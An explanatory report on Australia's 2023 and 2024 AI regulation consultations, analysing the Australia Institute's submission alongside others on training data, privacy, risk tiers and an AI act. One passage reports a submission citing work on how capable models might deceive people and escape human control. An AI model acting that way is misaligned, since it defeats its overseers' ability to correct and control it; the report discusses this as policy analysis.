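# The Australia Institute and Australia's Safe and Responsible AI Consultations

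## What were the consultations, and who spoke for the Australia Institute?

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources ("the department") has run two public consultations on how the Australian Government should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). In June 2023 it published a broad discussion paper on risks and laws. In September 2024 it sought views on mandatory guardrails, meaning legal duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight for those who develop or deploy high-risk AI.

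The Australia Institute, a think tank in Canberra, responded to the first consultation in July 2023. Jordan Guiao wrote its seven-page submission, *No ‘Responsible AI’ without transparency and accountability* (2023), which made five recommendations, on training data, privacy, copyright, corporate funding and the most harmful uses of AI.

No submission by the institute to the second consultation has come to light, but the public record may be incomplete. *Published responses*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' web page collecting the 2024 submissions, counts more than 300 of them, notes that most senders agreed to publication, and warns that technical faults may have left some material out. The institute could have written in confidence, but the people who ran its technology program had left by then, so it more likely sent nothing.

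### How a departmental consultation works

A federal department normally consults before ministers settle on a policy. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Best practice consultation* (2023) describes the process for officials whose proposals may lead to regulation. Officials publish a paper that sets out the problem and invites comment from anyone. They then report the main views to the ministers who will decide, including where respondents agreed and differed. They must also explain how the preferred option changed in response, or why dissenting views did not prevail. For substantial reforms, the guidance recommends starting with a discussion paper to avoid drafting an unnecessary law.

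According to the same guidance, a consultation usually runs for 30 to 60 days. The department first set a deadline of 26 July 2023, which gave people 55 days, and then accepted submissions until 4 August, for a total of 64 days.

A submission has very little formal weight. The Office of Impact Analysis tells officials that "dissenting views need not be accommodated", provided they treat those views with respect. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Terms of use* for its consultation website add that publishing a submission neither endorses it nor commits the government to any course of action. So a submission works more like evidence than a vote. It can point officials to a gap in the law or suggest a remedy they had not considered, but they remain free to ignore it.

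The Australia Institute's seven-page submission was one of over 500 to the first consultation, 448 of them public, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2023). The Australian Government's official reply, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024), says about a fifth came from people writing in a personal capacity. It mostly describes opinions collectively ("many submissions", "industry groups") and quotes few contributors by name, which makes it hard to trace any later decision to the institute's submission.

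### The 2023 discussion paper

The department released the discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, on 1 June 2023, about six months after the American company OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT. In February, officials had sent their minister, Ed Husic, a briefing marked "Urgent" that called for a "rapid response" to ChatGPT. Capital Brief reported this in *How ChatGPT set off alarm bells inside the Albanese government* (2023), using emails the news site had obtained under freedom of information law. The briefing mentioned press coverage of job security and the integrity of academic qualifications.

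Husic also asked that month for a quick scientific assessment. The *Rapid Response Information Report* (Bell, Burgess and colleagues, 2023) covered the opportunities and risks of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, over the next two, five and ten years, and what other advanced economies were doing about them. Husic received it in March and held it until June, when he released it alongside the discussion paper. The press release from the Minister for Industry and Science, *Safe and responsible AI*, presented the consultation as a check on whether Australia's existing safeguards were still fit for purpose.

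The National Law Review's *Australia* (2023) noted that the government credited tools like ChatGPT with prompting the consultation but also asked about automated decision-making. The law firm Cornwalls' *Mind the Gap* pointed out that the department's definition of AI included simple rules-based algorithms, so a program that calculates welfare debts from a fixed formula would have been in scope along with chatbots.

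Australia had no statute written for AI. The department's paper surveyed a patchwork of existing laws, which the lawyers Mellis and Thomas (2023), in *An AI balancing act*, sort into general and sector-specific laws. Among the general laws, the Privacy Act 1988 governs the personal information that goes into an AI system, and the Australian Consumer Law covers AI sold as a consumer product. Among the sector-specific laws, the Therapeutic Goods Act 1989 applies when software serves as a medical device. There was also the AI Ethics Framework of November 2019, a set of eight voluntary principles for companies.

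### Risk tiers

The department proposed adding a form of risk-based regulation to this patchwork, in which duties grow with the harm that a use of AI could cause. Such a scheme regulates uses, so the same language model would attract almost no duties when sorting a company's internal mail but many when advising someone in an emergency.

The department attached a draft with three tiers. *Have your say on the regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Australia*, a client guide from another law firm, King & Wood Mallesons, summarises the tiers as follows.

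| Tier | Expected impact | Conditions of use | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Minor; limited, reversible or brief | Basic self-assessment, a general explanation, user training | Spam filter |
| Medium | High; ongoing and difficult to reverse | Detailed self-assessment, plain-language notices, further risk management | First assessment of a business loan applicant's creditworthiness |
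| High | Very high; systemic, irreversible or perpetual | Impact assessment with peer review by outside experts, published explanations, further risk management | Surgical robot |

The draft left much to companies and drew an unclear line between its upper tiers, and both features bear on the arguments that followed. An organisation would have judged for itself which tier its system belonged in, with outside experts involved only at the top. The upper tiers were hard to separate because a harm that is "difficult to reverse" can be close to an irreversible one. Mellis and Thomas, in a companion article, list AI for hiring staff as a medium-risk example, whereas the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, classed recruitment systems as high-risk. A job applicant screened out by a faulty system would have been protected by the employer's self-assessment under the Australian draft, rather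 than by the rules for the strictest permitted category, as the European proposal provided.

Even the draft's top tier set conditions under which a use could go ahead. Unlike some overseas schemes, the draft had no tier for banned uses. The department raised bans separately, in its questions.

The Australian Government later reported a consensus among submitters that a risk-based approach was appropriate, but disagreement about how to carry it out. Floreani (2023) took a fairly typical position in *Submission*, written for the advocacy group Digital Rights Watch, supporting risk-based regulation but doubting that this draft was sophisticated enough to work and refusing to trust AI companies to regulate themselves.

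### The questions, and the choice of law

The discussion paper ended with 20 questions, which Cornwalls reprinted in full. Most were open-ended. Question 10 was whether any high-risk applications should be banned completely, and by what criteria. Question 19 was how a risk-based approach could apply to general-purpose systems such as large language models, which have no single use to assess for risk. Question 20 was whether the approach should be a voluntary tool or compulsory under regulation and, if compulsory, whether it should apply to public bodies, private ones, developers (who build a system), deployers (who put it to use), or all of them.

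Question 20 drew on a list of measures that the department had arranged on a scale from voluntary to regulatory, and Mellis and Thomas discuss each one. At the voluntary end, an industry writes its own code of conduct. Under co-regulation, industry still writes the code, but a statute sets penalties for breaking it. Technical standards can be voluntary or regulatory, depending on whether a law requires them. The list also included bans and moratoriums (suspensions of an activity). Legislation gives companies certainty about their duties and the consequences of breaking them, but parliament cannot rewrite a statute as fast as an industry can rewrite a code.

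Anyone who wanted binding rules then had to say whether to put them in a standalone AI act or in existing laws. A standalone act would be one new law on AI covering the whole economy. Amending existing laws would mean adding provisions on AI and personal data to privacy law, provisions on AI in medicine to medical device law, and so on. In the table's loan assessment example, a standalone act would give the lender the same basic duties of testing and explanation as a hospital or an employer using AI at the same level of risk. Under amended laws, the lender's duties would depend on what parliament had written into the statutes that apply to lending, and a use of AI that fell outside all the amended statutes might carry no such duties.

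By the Australian Government's count, submissions named at least ten existing legal frameworks that might need updating or clarifying for AI. Industry groups generally preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new laws or a specific AI act. The count can be used to support either position, since it suggests both that existing law already reaches most of the places where AI does harm and that amending each law in turn would be slow and uneven work. The choice was still open in September 2024, when the department published its *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024), which set out both options and a third between them.

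### The institute and its technology centre

The New Daily (2019) described the Australia Institute as a progressive think tank set up in 1994 by John Langmore, then a Labor member of parliament, and the ethicist Clive Hamilton. It works mainly on economic, social and environmental policy. Its money comes from philanthropic trusts, individual donors, book sales, businesses, unions and non-government organisations, and it does commissioned research for bodies that share its values. It reports more than 21,000 financial supporters a year and refuses donations and commissions from political parties.

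The institute calls itself "fiercely non-partisan", and its slogan is that it barracks (cheers) for ideas, not parties. Critics, some of them in the Labor Party, say that several of its senior figures had worked for the Australian Greens, including Richard Denniss, the institute's executive director when it made its 2023 submission. The institute replies that it has no formal political affiliation. Either way, a reader in the department would have known roughly what to expect from it on regulating large companies.

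The institute added technology to its program late, launching the Centre for Responsible Technology on 20 November 2019 at an event it recorded as *The People vs Tech* (2019). Peter Lewis led the centre while remaining a director of the research and communications firm Essential Media. He was also a newspaper columnist and wrote *Webtopia*, a book about what had gone wrong with the web, according to MUP's author page, *Peter Lewis*. In the institute's launch statement, *Australia Institute Launches New Responsible Tech Initiative*, Lewis complained of an "unconstrained and unregulated march of digital disruption". The statement named four initial policy areas: helping parents raise "healthy digital kids", responsible data frameworks for organisations, the impact of AI on Australian jobs, and "rebuilding the public square", by which the centre meant online spaces for public debate.

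Only one of the four concerned AI, and only in relation to jobs. The Centre for Responsible Technology then published mostly about the big platforms. It backed a royal commission into Facebook and pressed the government to regulate Google's advertising business. When Google announced a fund for Australian technology, Lewis warned that such money always comes with conditions. Guiao expressed the same suspicion in the 2023 submission.

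The centre had a position on AI before ChatGPT, though. The Australia Institute's *Stronger Controls Around Artificial Intelligence Needed* reports that the centre, responding to an Australian Human Rights Commission paper on human rights and technology, asked for formal regulation in place of voluntary ethical codes. It wanted developers to complete a "Technology Impact Statement" before launching a new AI system, and a named human to authorise every automated decision and answer for it. It also endorsed a moratorium on facial recognition until safeguards were in place. Lewis's example was Robodebt, the government's automated scheme for recovering supposed debts from welfare recipients. Lewis thought proper scrutiny beforehand would have shown that it was harming vulnerable people who had no clear way to seek redress. These duties are more specific than anything in the five recommendations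 of 2023. They concern the moment of decision, while the later submission focuses on data and corporate power.

Jordan Guiao, a research fellow at the centre, had spoken for its research on social media influencers, which found that people who promote brands to their followers face little oversight and looser rules than traditional advertisers. Guiao complained that influencers were "profiting while spreading misinformation and shoddy advice online". The AI submission came from the same line of work. It gave a policy researcher's view of technology companies and the rules they escape, and contained little about how AI systems work internally.

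The submission seems to have been among the last things the centre produced. In December 2023, four months after the consultation closed, Lewis and Guiao announced a new Centre of the Public Square at Per Capita, another Australian think tank, with Lewis as convenor and Guiao as responsible technology director. They thanked the Australia Institute for its support and said they would work with the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney in 2024 on the impact of AI across industries. The Australia Institute's web page for the old centre, *Centre for Responsible Technology*, is now labelled "Defunct", and the AI submission is still first in its list of latest research.

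## What did the 2023 submission argue?

Guiao treated AI mainly as a problem of corporate power. The largest technology companies were racing to dominate the consumer market. Guiao thought the ethical frameworks, safety manifestos and pledges of recent years needed regulation and oversight to back them up. Governments had already learned from earlier digital technologies how a lack of rules could harm privacy, public debate and competition.

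The submission's evidence is light. Eight of its eleven footnotes cite news or magazine articles, and the other three cite government pages. That is normal for such a short document, and the recommendations could still be sound, but many of the factual claims are only as reliable as the news stories behind them.

### Training data

Guiao called the largest AI products privately owned "black boxes" because neither regulators nor the public know how they work or what data went into them. Developers train them on public posts without the writers' knowledge, and on books and articles without the authors' consent. They also use data that people provided for another purpose or assume is private, such as health and financial records. Guiao wanted the government to make companies such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon disclose which datasets they train on and where they got them.

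The recommendations on privacy and copyright depend on this one. Novelists can't ask for payment, and email users can't complain about a breach of privacy, unless they know their material went into a model. How much disclosure would help them depends on details that Guiao left out. One of the submission's examples is BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished book manuscripts that OpenAI used. If a developer could comply by publishing the name "BookCorpus", a novelist would still have to find out whether the collection included a particular manuscript. The novelist could check a list of titles, but providing one would take the developer more work.

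Guiao also didn't say whether companies would report to the public or only to a regulator, which matters when a company regards its data as a trade secret. In its *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (2023), Reset.Tech Australia, a policy group concerned with digital threats to democracy, called for developers to report on how they build and oversee their algorithms, where the data comes from, and how they test and adjust the results. It thought they could do so without giving away trade secrets.

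Guiao complained that outsiders don't understand how the products work, but the remedy covers only the training data. Even a complete list of that data would leave much unexplained, because it shows what a model learned from and is a poor guide to what the model can do. McCalman, Caetano and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, the submission of the nonprofit Gradient Institute, that new abilities emerge unpredictably as developers train models with more computing power. Developers have found some dangerous abilities only after release.

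### Privacy, and the Gmail example

The Privacy Act was under review in 2023. Guiao accepted that the review dealt with "personal information" at length, but wanted the Act to name AI and apply three principles to it. Data minimisation means a company uses no more data than its product needs. Purpose limitation means it uses data only for the purpose it gave when collecting it. On the third principle, consent, Guiao only complained that many datasets are used in ways their owners never intended.

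Guiao illustrated purpose limitation with Gmail. People open an account to send and receive email. Google has to store and process their messages to deliver them, and filtering out spam arguably serves the same purpose. Training a chatbot on the messages is a different purpose, and Guiao thought most people would never foresee it. Under a strict purpose limitation, Google would have to ask users again before training on their mail. Guiao didn't say whether a user who refused could lose the account, or whether silence would count as consent. Reset.Tech Australia did address the second question. It wanted people to be able to opt out of AI that affects them, and thought that asking them to opt in was often more powerful.

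Data minimisation would protect the Gmail user less than it seems to. Guiao defined the minimum as what an AI product needs for its "effective operation". Language models generally improve with more text, so Google could argue that it needs all the mail it has.

The Gmail example is also hypothetical. It explains purpose limitation well, but Guiao offered no evidence that Google had trained a model on private email. The submission states that Google had quietly changed its terms so that any data captured by its products could train its AI, but the headline of the article it cites, from the technology site The Verge, refers to "scraped web data", not private email. Another footnote cites Google's settlement of nearly US$392 million, which concerned location tracking.

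The Act also probably didn't need to mention AI, since it already governed personal information regardless of what software handled it. An explicit mention might have removed some uncertainty. But McCalman and colleagues warned about rules that depend on a definition of AI, because experts don't agree on one and a developer could alter a product to fall outside it. They made privacy law a priority for reform, but as part of general law that would cover other software too.

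### Payment for authors

Guiao wanted compensation for copyright holders and for the owners of "any data" used in training, including authors, artists, musicians, journalists and programmers. Guiao argued that AI companies earn money from products built on other people's work, and called for an investigation of what the companies had scraped, on what terms, and with what effect on creators. OpenAI had just agreed to license news stories from the Associated Press, a news agency. Guiao found such deals encouraging but wanted a mandate for every owner of a large AI system, including those that would never volunteer.

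The evidence came from the United States. Guiao cited a class action over personal data that OpenAI had scraped from the internet, a separate suit by authors, and the strikes by Hollywood actors and writers. Both suits were only weeks old. They showed that people objected to the practice but had not settled whether it was illegal, even in the United States.

Guiao did not address whether training a model infringes copyright under Australian law, or what happens when a developer copies the material overseas. A duty to pay must rest on either a right that training already infringes or a new right that parliament creates, and Guiao did not say which. Read literally, the phrase "any data" also covers everyone who ever posted on a scraped forum, and the sum owed to each would probably be too small to be worth paying out. Guiao did not suggest a rate or a body to collect the money.

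### Google and the National AI Centre

Guiao conceded that governments may be unable to match technology companies' spending and that large sums from the companies may be welcome. But Guiao argued that any government or non-profit body that took the money should face independent oversight, because the companies have a stake in what it promotes. Guiao's example was the National AI Centre, then run by CSIRO, the national science agency. The centre was building AI networks, promoting governance models and holding training workshops across the country. Guiao described it as part of the Digital Future Initiative, Google's A$1 billion investment in Australia over five years.

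Official records contradict that description. The Australian Government's *Australia AI Action Plan 2021* (2021) lists the centre as a federal budget measure within Data61, CSIRO's data and digital arm, to coordinate Australia's AI expertise and help smaller businesses adopt the technology. SmartCompany's *Federal budget unpacks details of the government’s $124 million AI spend* reports that the centre and four related "capability centres" were to share $53.8 million over four years. The minister's press release, *Launch of National Artificial Intelligence Centre to back Australia's AI future*, presents the centre as part of the same plan and does not mention Google.

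Google launched its own initiative in November 2021, months after that budget. It included a partnership with CSIRO, according to CSIRO's *Google Australia announces 1 billion Digital Future Initiative* (2021), and this may be where the confusion began. Google's *One year of the Digital Future Initiative* describes two joint projects with CSIRO, one on coral-eating starfish and one on carbon in seagrass meadows, but doesn't list the National AI Centre among them.

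Guiao was right, though, that Google helped pay for the centre. Google became its first founding partner in 2022, as Brookes reported in *Google made founding partner of CSIRO's National AI Centre*. CSIRO's *Partner with the National AI Centre* says foundation partners "co-invest" with the centre but gives no amounts. CSIRO's *Privacy Policy for collaboration with NAIC* states explicitly that CSIRO, the department and Google jointly funded the centre.

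That policy also shows that Google's staff could have had a say in which AI projects a public body took up, which would have helped Guiao's case. Organisations could propose projects to the centre, and a panel reviewed the proposals. Some panel members came from outside CSIRO, and the centre could choose them from its foundation partners. It is unclear whether any of Google's staff ever sat on the panel. The policy is undated, but it describes the centre's staff as CSIRO employees, which places it before July 2024, when CSIRO handed the centre to the department.

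The centre faced some scrutiny because it belonged to a public agency and the Australian Government had promised to report each year, where possible, on its progress in carrying out the AI Action Plan. But a progress report is unlikely to reveal that a sponsor kept a subject off the agenda, which is the kind of influence Guiao feared.

To show that Google might use its influence this way, Guiao wrote that the company had "historically punished" research that questioned its AI models. The one example given was that Google had "fired" Timnit Gebru, whose research highlighted the inequality built into large models. But Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, told staff in December 2020 that Gebru had set conditions for staying and that the company had accepted her resignation. Gebru says she never resigned. Neither side disputes that her departure followed Google's refusal to approve a paper she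 had co-written on the risks of large language models. Dean said the paper fell below the company's standard for publication.

On either account, Google obstructed research critical of the kind of product it makes, so the case supports Guiao's concern. But the submission presents Gebru's version as fact and bases a general claim on one incident. The comparison with the National AI Centre is also inexact, because Gebru worked for Google, whereas the centre's staff worked for CSIRO and Google could not dismiss them. Google could have withdrawn its money, but the pressure this would have put on the centre depends on the amount, which CSIRO's pages don't give.

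### The register and the moratorium

Guiao's last recommendation was a risk register, a government list of the most harmful applications of AI, followed by a moratorium on those applications. AI development in general would continue. The submission gives three examples of possible entries: widespread political manipulation with deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio), social scoring systems that target particular groups, and automation in military systems and weapons.

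The submission doesn't say who would decide what goes on the list, beyond "the Australian Government". It could be a minister, a regulator, an expert panel or parliament. The choice matters because a minister could add a use quickly after a scandal and drop it as quickly under lobbying, while parliament would be slower and harder to lobby in private. The discussion paper had asked what criteria the government should use to ban an application, and Guiao gave only examples. The submission also sets no rule for when a moratorium would end. The centre's earlier proposal on facial recognition was better on this point because it tied the suspension to the introduction of safeguards.

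The examples show why criteria would be needed. Social scoring is a fairly well-defined practice, and a government can forbid its own agencies and local companies from doing it. "Widespread political manipulation" is an outcome, and people also use the tools that produce it to make satire and film effects. A moratorium would have to cover either the tools, including their harmless uses, or the deception, which people running covert campaigns would continue anyway.

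The phrase "military automation" could cover anything from a supply database to a weapon that picks its own targets. The Australian Government was already funding some of this work. Its 2021 plan included $10 million for Australian companies to develop AI for military intelligence data and for virtual reality and graphics. Unless the entry was much narrower, the register would have suspended the government's own program.

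Guiao considered these three dangers "very plausible", but dismissed forecasts that AI could end life on Earth, along with forecasts of tremendous economic growth or an end to scarcity, as "little more than hype". The submission named nobody who held these views and answered none of their arguments. A few pages later, Guiao wrote more mildly that doomsday scenarios "can appear far-fetched".

Others in the same consultation took the worst forecasts seriously. Good Ancestors, an Australian policy group, asked the government to acknowledge potential catastrophic and existential risks. McCalman and colleagues explained how such harm could come about, citing research in which language models could already help make chemical weapons and pandemic agents, and theoretical work on how more capable models might deceive people and escape human control. One can doubt parts of this argument, but a critic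 could test its steps, and calling it "hype" doesn't address any of them.

### Risk tiers, enforcement and a standalone act

Guiao never discussed the department's three risk tiers. The register would separate listed uses from unlisted ones, and the submission proposes no duties that increase with risk for unlisted uses. A program that ranks job applicants would have to meet the same data and copyright rules as one that suggests songs, with no extra testing or review unless it was bad enough to suspend.

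McCalman and colleagues discussed the tiers and rejected them. They objected mainly that a single level of risk can't describe a system, because the same system might be very likely to discriminate unfairly but very unlikely to spread misinformation. The standard controls for its tier would then probably include some that cost money and do nothing, and might leave out the one that would help. They wanted existing regulators to handle such risks, each in its own field, with help from a new body of technical experts.

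They made an exception for "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The danger from these models arises during development, before anyone has chosen a use, so the tiers would miss it. They proposed that developers have to show that a model poses no danger to public safety before releasing it, much as drug makers must show that a medicine is safe. But by their own account of the technology, testers can fail to find a dangerous ability that a model has. No developer could then prove that a model has none, and a strict version of the rule would block every frontier model. They seem to have expected a looser rule in practice, since they also wrote of an "acceptable risk threshold" that international standards would set.

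Reset.Tech Australia accepted the risk tiers but did not trust companies to rate their own products, since they have a reason to rate them low. It wanted regulators or legislators to write the criteria. It also asked for a further tier of "unacceptable" risks, which would have served much the same purpose as Guiao's register while keeping graded duties for lower risks. Under its proposal, a model might count as high-risk or unacceptable by default if its developer couldn't show consent or fair use of the training data. Guiao wanted companies to disclose their data but did not tie a model's risk rating to what they disclosed.

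The whole submission has the same gap. Guiao asked for binding regulation, "effective accountability measures and meaningful oversight", but named no regulator, no penalty and no power to audit. He didn't say who would find out if a company published a false list of its training data, or what would happen next. ADM+S's *Submission in response to the Discussion Paper on Safe and Responsible AI* (2023), from a research centre on automated decision-making, was more practical on this point. It called for unions and advocacy groups to have ways to enforce the rules and access to the evidence they would need, and raised the question of who along the supply chain should bear the burden of proof.

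Reset.Tech Australia spent much of its submission arguing from Australian experience that the rules had to be binding. Industry had drafted its own safety codes under the Online Safety Act, and the eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online safety, sent them back as too weak. When industry resubmitted them, the Commissioner accepted six, rejected two and began writing replacements for those two. Only eight platforms had signed a voluntary code on disinformation, and Telegram, a messaging service known for spreading disinformation, had not. In a December 2022 poll of 1,502 adults, 21 per cent trusted the social media industry to write its own codes.

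The group concluded that AI rules should be neither voluntary nor co-regulatory. That conclusion may be too strong for the safety codes, where co-regulation was slow but the Commissioner could reject a bad draft and write a better one. The voluntary code gave no one a similar power over platforms that didn't take part. Both cases suggest that someone needs the power to intervene, but Guiao's recommendations don't specify who would have it.

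Guiao did not call for a standalone AI act. The Privacy Act is the only statute the submission proposes to change, and its other recommendations could have been carried out through existing laws or a new one. McCalman and colleagues were much more definite, proposing that existing laws cover the uses of AI and that new law cover the development of frontier models.

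## Who argued for an AI Act in 2024?

By September 2024 the department had concluded from the first consultation that voluntary compliance was not enough in high-risk settings. It now asked which systems binding AI rules should cover, what duties they should impose, and what kind of law should contain them. People had four weeks to respond, until 4 October, according to the science news service Scimex (2024). The government's own guidance recommends slightly longer.

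### What counted as high-risk

The three tiers of 2023 were gone. In the department's proposals paper a system was either high-risk, and subject to the guardrails, or it wasn't. An organisation would decide by weighing six principles. Five of them name a kind of harm:

- to a person's human rights
- to physical or mental health or safety
- to a person's legal position or reputation
- to groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
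- to the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law

The sixth principle concerns how severe and widespread the harm would be, which includes how likely it is and how well any safeguards work.

Hiring software had been an example of medium risk in 2023. Under this scheme, the department now classed an automated CV scanner as high-risk if it determined whether someone was suitable for a job, because it could shut people out of work and discriminate against whole groups. Rostering software could also be high-risk, for instance if it ignored workers' caring duties. Software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not be high-risk.

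The department asked whether to ban any uses of AI but proposed no bans. It also intended to treat defence and national security separately, so the guardrails would probably not have covered the military systems on Guiao's proposed risk register.

General-purpose models needed a different test, because nobody can foresee all their uses. The department proposed to apply the guardrails to every such model, defined as one that people can use or adapt for a variety of purposes. This definition is so broad that it would cover a small free model that a student adapts for two tasks. The department seems to have seen the problem, since it also asked whether to set a threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, a measure of the computing power used in training. A threshold would exempt the student's model but could miss a model with dangerous abilities that was trained with less computing power.

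### The ten guardrails

The guardrails fall roughly into three groups.

| Purpose | Guardrails |
| --- | --- |
| Making the system safe | Manage risks (2); govern and protect data (3); test and monitor (4); keep humans able to intervene (5) |
| Treating people fairly | Tell people when AI is involved (6); let them challenge the outcome (7) |
| Proving it to others | Publish who is accountable (1); share information along the supply chain (8); keep records (9); certify compliance (10) |

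Under guardrail 4, the CV scanner's developer would have to choose performance measures that suit its purpose and test the scanner against them before selling it. For facial recognition, the department expected tests of accuracy across different social groups. An equivalent test for a CV scanner would check whether men and women with similar qualifications get similar scores. The department cited a hiring program that Amazon had scrapped because it favoured men. An employer using the scanner would have to watch for new problems and report serious failures to the developer, who would have to keep refining the product.

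However, the department set no pass mark, so a developer that found a gap between men and women would have to decide for itself how large a gap was acceptable. The department also left open whether the developer, an outside assessor or a government body would certify the result under guardrail 10. If developers certified themselves, the scheme would have much of the weakness of the 2023 self-assessments, though a regulator would have better records to inspect.

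Three guardrails deal directly with training data, the main subject of the institute's 2023 submission. Guardrail 3 would require developers to obtain data legally, track where it came from, check it for biases and disclose its sources. Guardrail 8 would require them to describe those sources to the businesses using their systems, with protection for trade secrets. Guardrail 9 would require them to keep a description of their datasets for authorities to inspect. Developers of general-purpose models would also have to evaluate their training data as part of the testing under guardrail 4.

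This was much of the disclosure Guiao had wanted, but the department didn't say whether "disclosed" meant disclosed to the public. It noted that the European Union requires a public summary of training content, and left the overlap with copyright to the Attorney-General's Department. A novelist might still have been unable to find out whether a model had been trained on a particular book, and the guardrails wouldn't have required any payment for its use.

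### Three ways to make them law

Option 1 was to amend existing laws one by one. Businesses and regulators already know those laws, and each law could deal with harm in its own setting. But agencies might adopt the guardrails differently or give them low priority. The department also pointed out that many existing laws bind the business that uses an AI system rather than the one that builds it, so an employer could have duties over a CV scanner while the company that trained it had none.

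Option 2 was a framework law that would set a single definition of high-risk AI and of the guardrails. These definitions would have no force until parliament amended another law to refer to them. That law's regulator would then enforce them using its existing penalties. This approach would make the wording consistent across laws but leave the gaps in their coverage.

Option 3 was a standalone AI act, enforceable in its own right. An independent regulator would oversee it, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers. The act could apply to developers before they put a product on the market. Sectors whose laws already offered similar protection, such as medical devices, could be exempt. The drawbacks were possible duplication, the work of coordinating regulators, and the time and money needed to set up enforcement.

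The department stated no preference, but its analysis leans towards the act (option 3). It thought good drafting could reduce the duplication under that option, but treated the gaps under the other two options as a result of relying on existing laws.

### Per Capita's submission

No 2024 submission from the Australia Institute has turned up, though the public record is incomplete. Per Capita, which the leaders of the institute's technology centre had joined, did respond. It published its *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) on its website on 9 October without naming an author, so the views can be credited only to Per Capita, not to Guiao or the institute.

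Per Capita started from the familiar concern that AI should benefit most Australians, not only large technology companies, but it proposed new remedies. It called for an AI Commissioner who would regulate the whole economy under an AI Act. It wanted the government to list the specific activities that count as high, medium and low risk, to avoid confusion and misclassification. It also wanted clarity about how the rules, and liability under them, would apply to products already on the market. The 2023 submission had named no regulator and ignored the risk tiers. Per Capita's four recommendations don't mention payment for authors or a moratorium.

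A low-risk list would have been useful even under the department's scheme, because companies on it would know they could ignore the guardrails. The medium-risk list is harder to understand, because neither the department's proposal nor Per Capita's recommendations include any duties for medium-risk AI. A company on that list would be in the same position as one on the low-risk list.

The point about existing products was a good one, because Guardrail 10 called for certification before a system went on the market, and ChatGPT had been there for almost two years. The department did propose a new assessment after retraining or any change that significantly affected compliance. That would probably have brought frequently updated models under the rules, but it might not have covered a hiring tool that its developer never changed again. Per Capita asked for an answer to the separate question of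 whether a company should be liable for harm it did before the law began, but did not propose one.

### Lists or principles

Per Capita argues for lists because they give certainty. If the law lists recruitment, both the maker of a CV scanner and a rejected applicant know that the maker has to comply. Under the principles, the maker would first have to judge how severe and how likely its own product's harms were, and it would save money by judging them small.

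CHOICE, a consumer group, preferred principles to a list, arguing in *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) that principles were more likely to cover future kinds of high-risk AI. The proposals paper describes a case that supports this, in which a chatbot reportedly encouraged a Belgian man to end his life. The European and Canadian lists of high-risk uses, which the department reproduced, do not include chatbots that people confide in, but the principle on mental health would cover them. The separate rule for general-purpose models might have covered many of these chatbots anyway.

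The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, disagreed with CHOICE about most things but agreed with it on this point. In *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024), it warned that an incomplete or outdated list gives "false certainty". It accepted examples as guidance, provided regulators had the means to keep them current.

Lists can also cover too much. CHOICE wanted a list of banned uses that regulators and others could add to or cut after consultation, and its first suggested entry was just "facial recognition technology". Read literally, that would stop people unlocking their phones with their faces, which the department had given as an example of a use that need not be high-risk. The Australian Human Rights Commission was more precise in *Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024). It wanted a moratorium on facial recognition in decisions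 with legal or similarly significant effects, or where the risk to human rights was high, until parliament passed a specific law. Unlike Guiao's moratorium, this one had a defined scope and an end point.

The Human Rights Commission also had the best answer to the general question. It proposed keeping the principles and adding a non-exhaustive list of uses that would automatically count as high-risk, such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. This would give the CV scanner's maker the certainty Per Capita wanted, and the principles would still cover uses not on the list. Companies with unlisted products would still have to judge whether those were high-risk, but far fewer companies would be in doubt.

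General-purpose models are a problem for either method because both start from a known use. CHOICE supported treating all of these models as high-risk. The Productivity Commission wanted to "wait and see" because rules based on speculative harms could cost more than they saved. But by 2024 some of the harms were no longer speculative. The department cited almost 150,000 new deepfake pornographic videos posted in the first three quarters of 2023 on the 40 most used sites for them. The Productivity Commission could fairly reply that the remedy is to punish the people who make such videos, and parliament had just made it a crime to create or share them. But a criminal law applies after the damage is done, and it doesn't require developers to make their tools harder to misuse.

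### A new act or existing law

Per Capita, CHOICE and the Human Rights Commission supported an AI act with an AI Commissioner. The Australian Academy of Science (2024) also backed the act, as did the Australian Communications Consumer Action Network (2024), which wanted a well-resourced regulator to enforce it.

CHOICE made the fullest argument for an AI act. It argued that separate reforms would protect people in some markets before others, and that harmful products could fall outside every sector's rules. People might also not know which law had been broken or where to complain. CHOICE compared an AI act to existing laws on medicines, aviation and gene technology. The aviation comparison is weak because an airline belongs to one industry, while employers, banks and hospitals all use AI. Gene technology is a closer comparison because it is also used in several fields.

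CHOICE also cited its early 2024 survey of 1,058 households, in which 77 per cent agreed that government should make businesses assess the risks of AI products before releasing them. This is evidence that people want the guardrails, but it doesn't help choose between the three options, since all of them were meant to deliver the guardrails.

The Productivity Commission opposed a new AI act. It said government should first ask whether existing rules already dealt with a risk, then whether it could clarify or amend them, and write new rules only if a gap remained and the benefits exceeded the costs. It said this approach "rules out option 3", the new act. In its view, the act would overlap with other laws, and courts would need years to settle what it meant, whereas they had already tested the existing rules. The Commission preferred to give current regulators more money and to regulate harmful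 outcomes whatever technology caused them.

It also insisted that AI be compared with what would happen without AI. A self-driving car should be judged against a competent human driver, not against a world with no crashes. This is a strong point, and it applies to hiring too. Human recruiters also discriminate, so a CV scanner with some bias could still be an improvement. But no one can make that comparison without test results, which guardrail 4 would have required developers to produce.

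The Productivity Commission's conclusion about option 3 goes further than its argument supports. Its own method allows new law where existing law leaves a gap, and the department had identified one in the lack of duties on developers before release. The Commission did not show how option 1 or 2 would close this gap. It even says in its submission that users have little control over the quality of the technology, which developers influence, and that responsibility should lie with whoever can manage the risk. That is a reason to regulate developers, most directly through an act.

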